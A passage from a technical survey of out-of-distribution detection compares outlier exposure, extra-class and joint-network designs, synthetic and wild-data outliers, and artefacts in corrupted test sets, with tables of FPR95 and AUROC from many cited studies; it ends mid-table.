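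The difference is largest with two classes. If a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, m may be 0.5, and s₃ is then 0.5 whatever the value of p. A photograph of an aeroplane, with p = 0, also scores 0.5. A perfectly trained cat-and-dog network with outlier exposure therefore can't separate the two photographs, although the first is plainly ID.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give a similar example, in which a classifier has to name the country of a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. One side differs by country and the other is common to all of them. The auxiliary outliers are poker chips. The correct prediction for the common side is uniform over the countries, which is also the target for poker chips, so outlier exposure gives both the same score. A classifier with an extra class for outliers separates them easily under s₁ or s₂. For example, s₂ is 1/K for the common side and 0 for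 a chip.

Dependence on m can be useful. The value of p depends on the auxiliary outliers, which may be unlike the ones a deployed system meets, while m comes from the ID data alone. A score that uses both can still draw on m when the auxiliary outliers are unrepresentative. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s₂ as the safest choice in an unknown situation, though they leave open whether s₃ is ever fundamentally better.

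### How close the designs come in practice

Real networks are not perfectly trained, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also ran experiments comparing outlier exposure, the extra class and a joint network, with the same architecture, training schedule and auxiliary data for all three. The joint network has K class outputs and a separate output that learns to tell ID data from outliers, and all the outputs share every layer except the last.

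Averaged over five combinations of ID and auxiliary data, FPR95 was 60.8% for a classifier trained without outliers and between 18.4% and 19.6% for every combination of these three designs with s₁, s₂ or s₃. Energy fine-tuning was not included in these averages. With photographs from OpenImages as the auxiliary outliers, its FPR95 was 18.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.2% for outlier exposure, and 35.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 35.0%. This comparison is less exact because the energy network was fine-tuned for only ten passes. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the extra class less competitive than outlier exposure, but that gap largely disappears when the training is the same.

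The designs differ more than their averages indicate. The table shows the FPR95, in percent, of networks trained on CIFAR-100 with OpenImages as auxiliary outliers.

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, no outliers in training | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| Extra class, s₁ | 11.6 | 93.9 |
| Extra class, s₂ | 37.1 | 84.5 |
| Outlier exposure, s₃ | 47.4 | 84.6 |

The extra class with s₁ caught most house numbers but did little better than chance on CIFAR-10, the near outliers. Adding the classifier's confidence made detection worse on house numbers and better on CIFAR-10. All three detectors trained with outliers did worse than the plain softmax score on CIFAR-10. The choice of score therefore matters a good deal for any particular kind of outlier, even if the differences cancel out across a benchmark.

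The choice of auxiliary data mattered even more. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 had OpenImages as its auxiliary outliers, outlier exposure wrongly accepted 54% of CIFAR-100 images. With 80 Million Tiny Images, it wrongly accepted 26%. Both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so that collection matches their subjects and style unusually well. (The two networks also differed in how the researchers altered the training images, but the plain softmax score was about the same in both cases.)

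### When the training outliers are too narrow

Li and colleagues tested the extra class with much less varied outliers. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, then tested it on the remaining 96 classes of CIFAR-100. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an extra class works only when the outliers in training are very similar to those in the test.

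Using only two outlier classes is a severe test, and the result fits the 2018 finding about variety. It also fits the good averages that Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained with nearly nine million OpenImages photographs, because almost any test outlier resembles something in a collection that large. The experiment shows that a network cannot be relied on to learn a general idea of "something else" from a few examples.

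The same limit applies to the other designs. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used only house numbers as auxiliary outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, outlier exposure detected nearly all house numbers, but its average FPR95 on other outliers was 64%, about the same as for a classifier trained without outliers. The extra class with s₁ accepted every image of uniform noise, although noise is usually among the easiest outliers to detect. Telling house numbers from photographs of animals and vehicles is so easy that a network can do it without learning anything useful about other images.

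Training on narrow outliers can still be the right choice when a developer knows which outliers to expect. If most unsuitable uploads to the pet insurer are photographs of receipts, a class for receipts will catch them, and the score s₁ is close to ideal for this purpose. But the insurer shouldn't rely on that class alone to catch other unsuitable uploads.

### The cost in accuracy

Training on outliers can also make the classifier less accurate under covariate shift. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, using small ImageNet photographs from 597 other classes as the auxiliary data. They tested both on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption and on photographs of the same classes from STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10 points. It improved detection for most kinds of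 semantic shift, though not for handwritten digits.

The loss function may explain why this happens. It trains the network to give flat predictions for anything that resembles the auxiliary outliers, and a blurred or unusual cat may resemble them more than it resembles the cats in the training data. When the probabilities are nearly equal, a small disturbance is enough to make the wrong class the most probable. The test images may also have contributed, since STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain photographs from ImageNet, as the auxiliary data did. But that can't explain the effect on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

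The 10-point figure includes every prediction, even those that a detector would flag. In a deployed system, some of the misclassified cats would go to a human reviewer, so some of the errors would lead to extra reviews rather than wrong labels. The extra reviews are still a drawback, because the plain classifier would have labelled many of those cats correctly.

A check on ordinary test images could easily miss this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy on such images barely changed, but did not select for accuracy on shifted ones. Li and colleagues describe the fall in ordinary accuracy in their experiment as significant. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same network design and kind of auxiliary data, but there outlier exposure lowered ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 95.1% to 94.6%. How much accuracy falls may therefore depend on details of training,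 and the experiment on covariate shift is worth repeating with other settings.

One way to avoid this drawback is to leave the classifier unchanged and run a second network for detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues combined a plain CIFAR-10 classifier with the outlier output of a separate joint network. The average FPR95 was 16.0%, compared with 16.1% when the joint network was used for both tasks. They treat the result as a curiosity, but it means that a developer can get nearly all the detection benefit without changing any predicted labels, although this requires running two networks on every input.

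The second network has to learn to distinguish the ID classes as well as to detect outliers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained it only to separate ID data from outliers, the combined detector's FPR95 rose to 21.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.4% to 41.9% on CIFAR-100. Learning to distinguish classes evidently gives a network features that also help it recognise outliers.

### Recent attempts to limit the cost

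Wan and colleagues trace part of the problem to the uniform target. A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it looks more like a truck than a cat. Outlier exposure still trains the network to give all three classes equal probability. Their method, AOE, replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction, softmax(f(x′)/T), where f(x′) are the logits and the network learns the temperature T during training.

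If the bus has logits of 4 for truck and 0 for the two animals, the network's prediction is 96% truck. With T = 4 the target becomes 58% truck and 21% for each animal, whereas outlier exposure would use 33% for all three. The network becomes less confident about the bus but can still give truck a higher probability than either animal.

AOE recovered some of the lost accuracy. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the plain classifier was 86.4% accurate, outlier exposure lowered this to 85.8%, and AOE raised it to 86.5%. On CIFAR-10, AOE recovered less than half of the 0.4 points lost. Detection also improved slightly in most cases. The accuracies were measured on ordinary ID images, so they are only weak evidence that AOE would prevent the much larger losses under covariate shift.

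Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moved the outlier training from the predictions to the features. Their method, RecOE, learns two small sets of directions in feature space, one that captures how ID features vary and one that does the same for auxiliary outliers. To score an input, it reconstructs the input's features from each set and compares the errors:

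S(x) = E_aux(x) − E_in(x),

where E_aux and E_in are the squared reconstruction errors. An ID image should have a small E_in and a large E_aux, and therefore a high score. The loss penalises large errors in the matching set, small errors in the opposite set, and overlap between the two sets.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, RecOE had an FPR95 of 4.4%, against 13.8% for outlier exposure, and both had an accuracy of about 94.6%. On ImageNet-1K, RecOE had an AUROC of 91.1%, Mahalanobis++ 88.1%, and outlier exposure 81.6%. Mahalanobis++, a recent version of the Mahalanobis detector that uses no outliers, beat ordinary outlier exposure even though its network was less accurate (68.7% against 75.9%).

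RecOE's advantage depended on the auxiliary data. In another test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. RecOE's AUROC was then 80.8%, five points below outlier exposure's, but its FPR95 was still better, at 63.6% against 69.2%.

Another version freezes the whole classifier and trains only the two sets of directions. The classifier therefore makes the same predictions as before on every input, including shifted ones, and its accuracy doesn't change. This version had an AUROC of 88.2% and an FPR95 of 46.8% on ImageNet-1K. Mahalanobis++, which used no outlier data, had 88.1% and 49.5% on the same network. Much of the benefit of training on outliers therefore seems to come from changing the network's features, which can also reduce accuracy.

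### Results with and without outliers on OpenOOD

Wan and colleagues compared methods that train on outliers with methods that don't, using the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, which fixes the datasets and training details. T2FNorm, one of the methods that don't train on outliers, normalises the network's features during training. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| ID data | Test outliers | Softmax, no outliers | T2FNorm, no outliers | Outlier exposure | AOE |
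|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 79.8 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.3 | 82.7 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.1 | 93.4 | 88.2 | 89.2 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that methods with outlier exposure generally do better. The table supports this for near outliers, with a large gain on CIFAR-100. For far outliers, however, T2FNorm, which trains without outliers, beat ordinary outlier exposure on all three in-distribution datasets. On ImageNet, outlier exposure detected far outliers less well than the plain softmax score did, and AOE made up only part of the difference.

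The gains on near outliers may also be partly due to the choice of data. For the CIFAR datasets, the near outliers include TinyImageNet, and the auxiliary outliers are small ImageNet photographs of other classes, so the images are similar in style even though the classes don't overlap. On the larger ImageNet test, where the auxiliary outliers are the 800 remaining ImageNet-1K classes and the near outliers come from separate collections, exposure improved the AUROC by only 1.2 points.

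This differs from the 2018 results, in which exposure improved the average for every ID dataset, often by 10 points or more. Part of the reason is that developers without outliers now have much stronger methods to choose from than the softmax score of an ordinary classifier, which was the main alternative in 2018.

### Where auxiliary outliers come from

Auxiliary data is easy to find for ordinary photographs and English text. Researchers have used web images, unused classes from large datasets, Wikipedia and general web text. However, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, one such collection, withdrew it after other researchers pointed out offensive images in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages as a replacement but found that it worked somewhat less well for the CIFAR datasets.

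The developer also has to make sure the auxiliary data doesn't differ from the ID data in some trivial way. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that shrinking the two sets of images with different methods was enough to spoil the training. The network learned to recognise the resizing method, so it separated the training data perfectly but got no better at detecting new outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem with text, and detection improved significantly after they processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the ID data.

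A useful collection of outliers needs both difficult and simple examples. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, the network became better at detecting the hardest ones but slightly worse at detecting simple ones such as noise.

In some fields, suitable outliers are hard to collect. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a factory that listens for faults in its machines. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are rare, so a varied set of faulty recordings is much harder to obtain. Similarly, for a system that translates from a less widely spoken language, large and diverse collections of other text in that language may not exist. Recordings of street noise or pages of English would be easy to add, but a detector could learn the same kind of shortcut from them as from the resized images.

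Medicine is an intermediate case, since hospitals may have records of many conditions outside a classifier's list. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a skin-disease classifier whose auxiliary outliers came with their own diagnoses. Its developers gave each outlier disease a separate output and added up those probabilities to get the outlier score. This worked much better than putting all the outlier diseases into one class. When auxiliary examples are few but well documented, the extra labels can partly make up for the small number of examples.

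Hofmann and colleagues designed the loss for their text detector so that it can use however many outliers are available. The detector computes a squared distance d² between an input and the ID data, and treats exp(−d²) as the probability that the input is ID. Leaving out a constant factor, the loss is

L = sum over ID data of d² − λ · sum over outliers of log(1 − exp(−d²)).

An outlier at d² = 0.1 has a 90% probability of being ID and adds 2.35 to the second sum, before multiplying by λ. At d² = 3 it adds only 0.05, so the loss mainly pushes away the outliers that still look like ID data. If λ is zero, only the ID term remains. A factory with recordings of only three kinds of fault could use a small λ, so that the detector learns from them but still depends mostly on how healthy machines sound.

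## Synthetic and unlabelled substitutes for labelled outliers

A factory with recordings of three kinds of fault can train a detector on them, but many developers have no labelled outliers. They can make artificial ones by altering ID data, by sampling points in a network's feature space, or by using a generative model. They can also use wild data, the unlabelled inputs that a deployed system receives.

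### Cutting, pasting and noise masks

Many methods for altering images come from factory inspection. CutPaste copies a patch from one part of a photograph and pastes it onto another. The patches rarely have the shape of a real scratch or stain, so later methods use irregular shapes. DRAEM takes its shapes from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that looks like clouds. It keeps the areas where the noise exceeds a threshold as a mask, and inside the mask it blends in a texture from an unrelated photograph:

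x′ = (1 − β)x + βt,

where x is the original pixel value, t is the texture's value and β is the opacity. With an opacity of 0.5, a bright pixel of 0.8 and a dark texture value of 0.2 give 0.5. Pixels outside the mask stay the same, so the developer has a correct label for every pixel without any manual work.

*ASBench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) combined twelve ways of making synthetic defects with four detectors on five collections of industrial images. No method was best everywhere. CutPaste had the highest AUROC (0.964) on a collection with simple textures, while a diffusion-based method had the highest (0.973) on photographs of tiles. Standard measures of image quality hardly correlated with detection, so more realistic defects did not make better detectors. One generator that learns from a few real defects reached only 0.690 on the tiles, compared with 0.947 for DRAEM's noise masks.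 Zhang and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than realism, because a detector can overfit to close copies of a few defects.

Developers can also alter images to train ordinary classifiers. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* presents a method called ASCOOD. Its CIFAR-100 version shuffles the 10% of pixels that most affect the class's logit, which destroys much of what identifies the object but keeps the background.

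On CIFAR-100, ASCOOD had an average AUROC of 0.914 over five kinds of far outlier, compared with 0.868 for outlier exposure with TinyImageNet as the auxiliary data. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.983 and 0.928. Most of the CIFAR-10 gain came from two of the five test datasets, and outlier exposure was slightly better on house numbers and scenes. The kind of alteration mattered more on CIFAR-100, where adding Gaussian noise instead of shuffling pixels gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88. The versions that averaged 0.914 and 0.983 were the best of all those tried on these test outliers, so those figures probably overstate the method's performance slightly. ASCOOD still needs labelled validation outliers to tune its detection score.

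An altered image may not be an outlier. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that a rotated image keeps its meaning, while one reduced to its edges is clearly different from ID data. It treats all such images as "peripheral" data, between ID data and outliers, and trains the network to give them higher energy than unaltered images. A detector trained this way may wrongly flag a sideways photograph of a cat as an outlier when cats are an ID class.

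### Sampling outliers in feature space

A network's features for an image are a short list of numbers, so it is easier to make artificial features than artificial images. VOS fits a bell curve to the features of each class, samples points from the low-density edges, and trains the network on them as outliers. NPOS makes outliers by adding random changes to the features of ID examples, without fitting bell curves.

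BootOOD, which Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, introduced, mixes the features of two classes. A wolf may have features partway between those of two known animals, so mixtures are a plausible stand-in for near outliers. The method relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means spread out evenly at the same distance m from the overall centre. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from the centre, is −1/(C − 1). A mixture with a share λ of one mean and 1 − λ of another then lies at a distance of

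m √(1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 + 1/(C − 1))).

Every mixture is closer to the centre than the class means, which lie at distance m. With ten classes, an equal mixture of two lies at 0.67m, and a mixture of 90% and 10% lies at 0.89m. With only cats and dogs, an equal mixture falls exactly on the centre. BootOOD reinforces this difference in distance by training the features of mixtures to lie at one of four shorter distances, while the classifier continues to learn from real ID data. In principle, the length of an input's feature vector can then serve as its detection score.

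This worked on only one of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, feature length reached an AUROC of 0.924 against near outliers. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.431, which is worse than chance. Wang and colleagues instead used the entropy of the predicted probabilities there, which reached 0.831. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, they used the softmax score, which reached 0.842. They write that they chose each score on ID validation data, but ID data alone can't show which score best separates outliers.

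They also report that BootOOD beat every method on CIFAR-100, including those that train on real outliers. That ranking depends on which outlier exposure results they use. Wan and colleagues followed the same benchmark protocol and obtained 0.883 with outlier exposure, five points above BootOOD. BootOOD is still useful to developers who have no outliers, since it improved on the plain softmax score while keeping about the same classification accuracy.

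### Synthetic defects on real load carriers

Small load carriers are reusable containers that need checking for damage between uses. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) tested whether synthetic defects can replace real ones for this task. They used 3,085 photographs of four types of carrier, 1,156 of them showing defects. Even the good carriers have scratches and faded colours from earlier use, which makes the task harder than inspecting new products.

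Their classifier was a logistic regression on the features of a pretrained network. They made the synthetic defects with noise masks that lay mainly on the carrier and covered 1 to 3% of the image, to match the size of real defects. They ran the same comparison on MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs of five textures, such as wood and leather, and ten kinds of object. The table gives AUROCs on real defects and an angle that measures how much the synthetic defects differ from the real ones.

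| Images | Synthetic defects only | With 10% of the real defects | Angle between synthetic and real defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec textures | 0.995 | 0.994 | 42° |
| MVTec objects | 0.87 | 0.89 | 65° |
| Load carriers | 0.70 | 0.88 | 73° |

Synthetic defects were as useful as a tenth of the real ones on the textures, but much less useful on the load carriers. A developer who relied on the texture results would have greatly overestimated how useful synthetic defects would be on the load carriers.

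To compute the angle, Wahyudi and colleagues first took the average features of real defects minus those of good carriers. This difference, d_real, shows how a real defect typically changes the features. They then averaged the differences between each synthetic image and the good image it came from, to get d_syn. The angle between the two is

θ = arccos(d_syn · d_real / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖)).

An angle of 0° means that synthetic and real defects change the features in the same direction, and 90° means that the changes are unrelated. A linear classifier trained on synthetic defects learns to detect changes roughly along d_syn. On textures the angle was 42° (cosine 0.74), so about three quarters of the average change from a real defect lies in that direction. On load carriers it was 73° (cosine 0.29), so most of the change lies in directions that the classifier was not trained to detect. Sampling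 error explains little of the 73° angle, because the angle between two halves of the real carrier defects was only 23°.

The angle is a plausible but incomplete explanation. The MVTec objects have an angle of 65°, much closer to the carriers' angle than to the textures', yet synthetic defects worked fairly well on them. An average direction also doesn't capture how much individual defects vary, or how much they overlap with ordinary wear.

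### Why the same noise works in other detectors

DRAEM, DSR and SuperSimpleNet, which train with Perlin noise and no real defects, reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on the load carriers. The logistic regression reached only 0.65 when it trained on DRAEM's Perlin defects and 0.70 when it trained with the custom masks.

The difference probably lies in what each model learns from the synthetic defects. The logistic regression treats them as examples of the class it has to recognise, so it learns to detect blended textures and misses cracks that change the features in another way. DRAEM learns to restore a damaged image and to mark where the restored image differs from the input. A crack can stand out in this comparison even if it looks nothing like a blended texture. Wahyudi and colleagues conclude that, for such detectors, synthetic defects apparently only need to differ from good products.

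This would also explain why the type of noise hardly mattered. SuperSimpleNet scored between 0.87 and 0.89 across ten types, including checkerboards and salt-and-pepper noise. But it failed with the custom masks, scoring 0.42, because they were too small for it. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the three detectors are larger networks that learn from images of good carriers, while the logistic regression uses fixed features. A fairer test would use the synthetic defects in both roles within the same network.

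With 10% of the real defects, the logistic regression did better than the three detectors on two types of carrier, about as well on the third and worse on the fourth. Collecting some real defects can therefore still be worthwhile.

### Painting unusual objects into street scenes

Synthetic outliers can also work well as examples of a class. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used them to train object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and name them. A detector normally learns to treat everything outside its list of classes as background, so it may draw no box around a sheep on the road. A method that finds outliers by scoring boxes would then miss the sheep.

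ChatGPT supplied a list of 90 objects that would be unusual in a street. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then painted these objects into street photographs, either on empty road or in place of an existing object. It sometimes painted the wrong object, such as another car instead of a penguin, so a second model, Grounding DINO, checked each result. If it found the penguin, it drew a tighter box around it. If it found a car, the original image was restored, and if it found nothing, the box was removed. The detector was then trained on 15,604 painted outliers as one extra class, alongside the real objects.

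The table compares this detector with VOS and with a detector trained only on ID objects, for which any box counted as an outlier. The test images contain real outliers.

| Detector | RoadObstacle: found, of 557 | RoadObstacle: false alarms | RoadAnomaly: found, of 731 | RoadAnomaly: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID objects only | 142 | 144 | 445 | 6,772 |
| VOS | 16 | 17 | 291 | 2,359 |
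| Painted outliers | 474 | 471 | 419 | 1,222 |

VOS found very few obstacles because its artificial features only teach the detector how to label a box, while the painted outliers also teach it where to draw one. On RoadAnomaly, whose photographs come from the web and are less like the training images, the detector trained with painted outliers found slightly fewer objects than the ID-only detector but raised far fewer false alarms.

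Twenty of the 90 painted objects also occur in the test images, which might have made the test too easy. When Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20, average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell by at most 1.5 points for one detector. Another detector lost 3.6 points on one dataset, but it lost 4.1 when they instead removed 20 objects that don't occur in the tests. The loss therefore seems to come from less variety rather than from the removal of matching objects.

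Accurate labels also mattered. The check found 1,307 cars that the generator had replaced with other cars. Restoring the original images raised the average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%, because the detector was no longer trained to treat some cars as outliers.

This method needs no photographs of real outliers from the street, but it still relies on outside knowledge. Stable Diffusion can generate a penguin only because it was trained on pictures of penguins, and the detectors started from networks pretrained on large collections of everyday objects. A developer who inspects load carriers can't count on similar help, because few images on the web show cracked load carriers.

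### Uniform noise as an outlier

For tables of numbers, the simplest synthetic outlier is a row with a random value in every column. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added such rows to training sets that already contained a few real outliers of a known kind. In the paper's example, a detector trained only on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure would treat very low blood pressure as healthy, because it is rare among healthy patients but even rarer among those with high blood pressure.

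If the values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, healthy patients might have a density of 0.01 at some low value, and known outliers a density of 0.0001. The density ratio is then 100, which strongly favours "healthy". If half the training outliers are uniform noise with a density of 1, the outlier density becomes 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5, or about 0.5. The ratio falls to 0.02, and the detector now flags a patient with that value.

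The effect was large on NSL-KDD, a network traffic dataset with four types of attack. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, whose chance level is the share of attacks in the test data.

| Attack | Chance | Without synthetic outliers | With synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (unknown) | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.793 |
| Probe (unknown) | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.649 |
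| Remote access (unknown) | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.486 |

(The paper's text names remote access as the known attack, but its results tables name privilege escalation.)

Without synthetic outliers, the classifier did worse than chance on two of the three unknown attacks. Adding noise improved detection of all three but made the known attack harder to detect. Just one synthetic point for every thousand real ones raised the score for denial of service to 0.744.

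A detector's results on synthetic outliers are a poor guide to how well it will detect unknown ones. Lau and colleagues found that validation scores on a mix of normal data, known outliers and synthetic outliers were always high and usually perfect. The detectors could still do poorly on unknown outliers, especially harmful text, which was represented as lists of 384 numbers. A network can separate random lists of numbers from real sentences without learning to tell unusual sentences from normal ones. Lau and colleagues therefore used the validation loss rather than the validation score to decide when to stop training.

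### Learning from wild data

WOODS, the method that Katz-Samuels and colleagues introduced for learning from wild data, trains a detector g and a classifier f together on that data and labelled ID data. It solves a constrained problem:

- minimise the share of wild inputs that g accepts,
- while g flags at most a share α of the ID data,
- and the average classification loss of f on the ID data is at most τ.

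The first line alone would lead the detector to flag everything. The second line prevents this by limiting false alarms on inputs known to be ID. If a share π of the wild data is ID, then

wild acceptance = π × ID acceptance + (1 − π) × outlier acceptance.

If a detector keeps accepting 95% of ID data, it can accept less of the wild data only by rejecting more outliers. It can therefore learn from the outliers without anyone labelling them.

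How well this works depends on the share of outliers in the wild data. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. If half the wild inputs are outliers, it accepts 97.5% of the wild data when it accepts every outlier and 47.5% when it rejects them all. If only 1% are outliers, the figures are 95.05% and 94.05%. In a sample of 1,000 wild inputs, chance alone shifts the acceptance rate by about 0.7 points, so this one-point difference would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

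The method also assumes that the ID part of the wild data resembles the labelled ID data. If customers start sending darker photographs of their cats, the detector can accept fewer wild inputs by flagging the dark photographs, and the limit on false alarms won't prevent this because the labelled photographs are all bright. A later method, SCONE, adds a margin intended to stop the detector from rejecting such inputs.

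### Six approaches on one set of apple leaves

The methods so far were evaluated in different tests, which makes it hard to compare how much each level of access to outliers helps. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, May 2026) compares six approaches on the same data. The ID data was 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, either healthy or with one of four diseases, and the test outliers were photographs of cars, textures and flowers. The approaches that train on outliers used 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a varied collection of objects that networks trained on ImageNet tend to misclassify with high confidence.

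WOODS received the same 1,600 images mixed with 1,505 leaves, all unlabelled, so about half of its wild data were outliers. The table gives accuracy on the leaves, averaged over the five classes, and AUROC for each kind of test outlier. The energy score has two rows, one with further training and one without.

| Approach | Outlier data in training | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
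| Softmax score | None | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | None | 0.942 | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Energy score | None | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| WOODS | Unlabelled mixture | 0.916 | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |
| Outlier exposure | Labelled | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Labelled | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class | Labelled | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

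All three methods that used labelled outliers did better than all the others. Energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 labelled outliers as the extra class, but Shah names it the best practical method on the grounds that it doesn't need labelled outliers, and treats the extra class as an upper bound. A developer who has such images could use either method, and the extra class is clearly better on these results.

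The results without labels are less encouraging for wild data. WOODS did much better than the softmax score, but giving each class its own yes-or-no output, which needs no outlier data, did almost as well as WOODS on cars and textures and better on flowers. The nearest-neighbour distance between features, which also needs no outliers, reached 0.81 on flowers with the original network.

WOODS was also hard to train. In early runs, the penalty for breaking the constraints kept growing until it dominated training, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap the penalty and raise the permitted share of false alarms from 5% to 10%. He expects WOODS to do better in deployment, where he thinks outliers would make up more than half of the wild data. But an app for apple growers may well receive mostly apple leaves, which would make the task harder.

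The softmax AUROC on flowers is 0.415 in the table but 0.58 in the paper's text, and 0.58 is almost exactly 1 − 0.415. One of the two values may come from a score with its sign reversed. If 0.58 is correct, the separate outputs still improve on softmax, but by about 0.21 rather than 0.38.

The success of the extra class seems to contradict OD-test, in which Shafaei and colleagues found that a binary classifier trained on one outlier dataset averaged only 68% accuracy on another. The two tests have the same structure, since the flowers, like the target datasets in OD-test, play no part in training. Several differences may explain the result:

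- ImageNet-O covers many kinds of object, while a validation dataset in OD-test could be as narrow as handwritten digits.
- The ID data here is much narrower. A network only has to learn what photographs of apple leaves look like to reject nearly everything else.
- The network had already learned general features from ImageNet, and it learned to separate the leaf diseases at the same time as the outliers.
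- Some of the lost accuracy in OD-test came from its thresholds, which don't affect AUROC.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether the detector learned to recognise apple leaves or just the style of one collection of photographs. Testing it on apple leaves from another orchard and camera would help settle the second question, because a detector that had learned only the style would flag them as outliers. Pear leaves, or apple leaves with an unfamiliar disease, would be a harder test of near outliers than flowers. Shah left out the rarer classes in the original collection, some of which could have served this purpose.

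All the results come from one dataset and one small network, a ResNet-18, with a limited search for good settings and no measure of variation between runs. The large gap between the extra class and WOODS is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of methods with similar scores could easily change with another network or crop.

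## How synthetic corruptions in a test set can overstate performance

Corrupted test images raise a similar doubt to the apple-leaf results, because a detector may respond to the corruption rather than to anything unusual about the subject. A test score is inflated if the same detector would score lower on the outliers it encounters in use.

### How a corruption test works

The best-known collection of corrupted images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. They applied four groups of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) to the ImageNet-1K validation photographs. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 19 types of corruption, each at five severities, which turns 50,000 photographs into 4.75 million test images.

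ImageNet-C was originally a test for classifiers that measures the share of corrupted images a classifier still labels correctly. To test a detector with it, a researcher can mix clean and corrupted images, treat the corrupted ones as outliers and compute the detector's AUROC.

Hendrycks and Gimpel already tested detection on noisy speech in 2016. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) describes a later reason for including corruptions. Some researchers want a detector to catch every input the classifier gets wrong, whether or not its class is new, so their tests include covariate shifts such as ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, a collection of art, cartoons and other renditions of known classes.

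### Cues in the pixels

Noise changes an image in ways unrelated to its subject. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of two neighbouring pixels with values a and b raises the expected squared difference between them from (a − b)² to (a − b)² + 2σ².

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels is between 0.002 and 0.010 in every clean photograph. Noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.02, so every noisy photograph has an average of about 0.022 or more. A detector that computes only this average would have an AUROC of 1 on noisy photographs of cats and dogs, but it would probably do little better than chance on clean photographs of wolves.

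Real detectors can respond to such cues even on an untrained network. Yang and colleagues ran common detectors on five image networks with random weights, testing them on images with the most severe blur and noise from ImageNet-C. The detectors tended to flag blurred images as outliers, with an AUROC above 0.5, but scored noisy images as more typical than clean ones. They performed at about chance on photographs of new classes.

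Yang and colleagues argue that a good detector should perform at chance on all these images, because an untrained network has no in-distribution (ID) data. This is too strict for the Mahalanobis detector, which computes its means and covariance from ID images whatever the network's weights. But the experiment shows that a detector can pick out blurred images even when its network has learned nothing about cats. The noise result shows that a pixel cue can also push scores in the wrong direction, so corruptions don't always inflate measured performance.

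### The black frame

Preparing test images can also leave accidental traces in them. The files that Liang and colleagues released with ODIN include small crops from TinyImageNet and LSUN, which many later papers used as test outliers. Techapanurak and colleagues found a two-pixel black frame around these crops. The frame covers 240 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, or 23%. They tested four detectors with and without it. The table gives AUROCs for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

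| Detector | TinyImageNet, frame | TinyImageNet, no frame | LSUN, frame | LSUN, no frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.845 | 0.809 | 0.819 | 0.792 |
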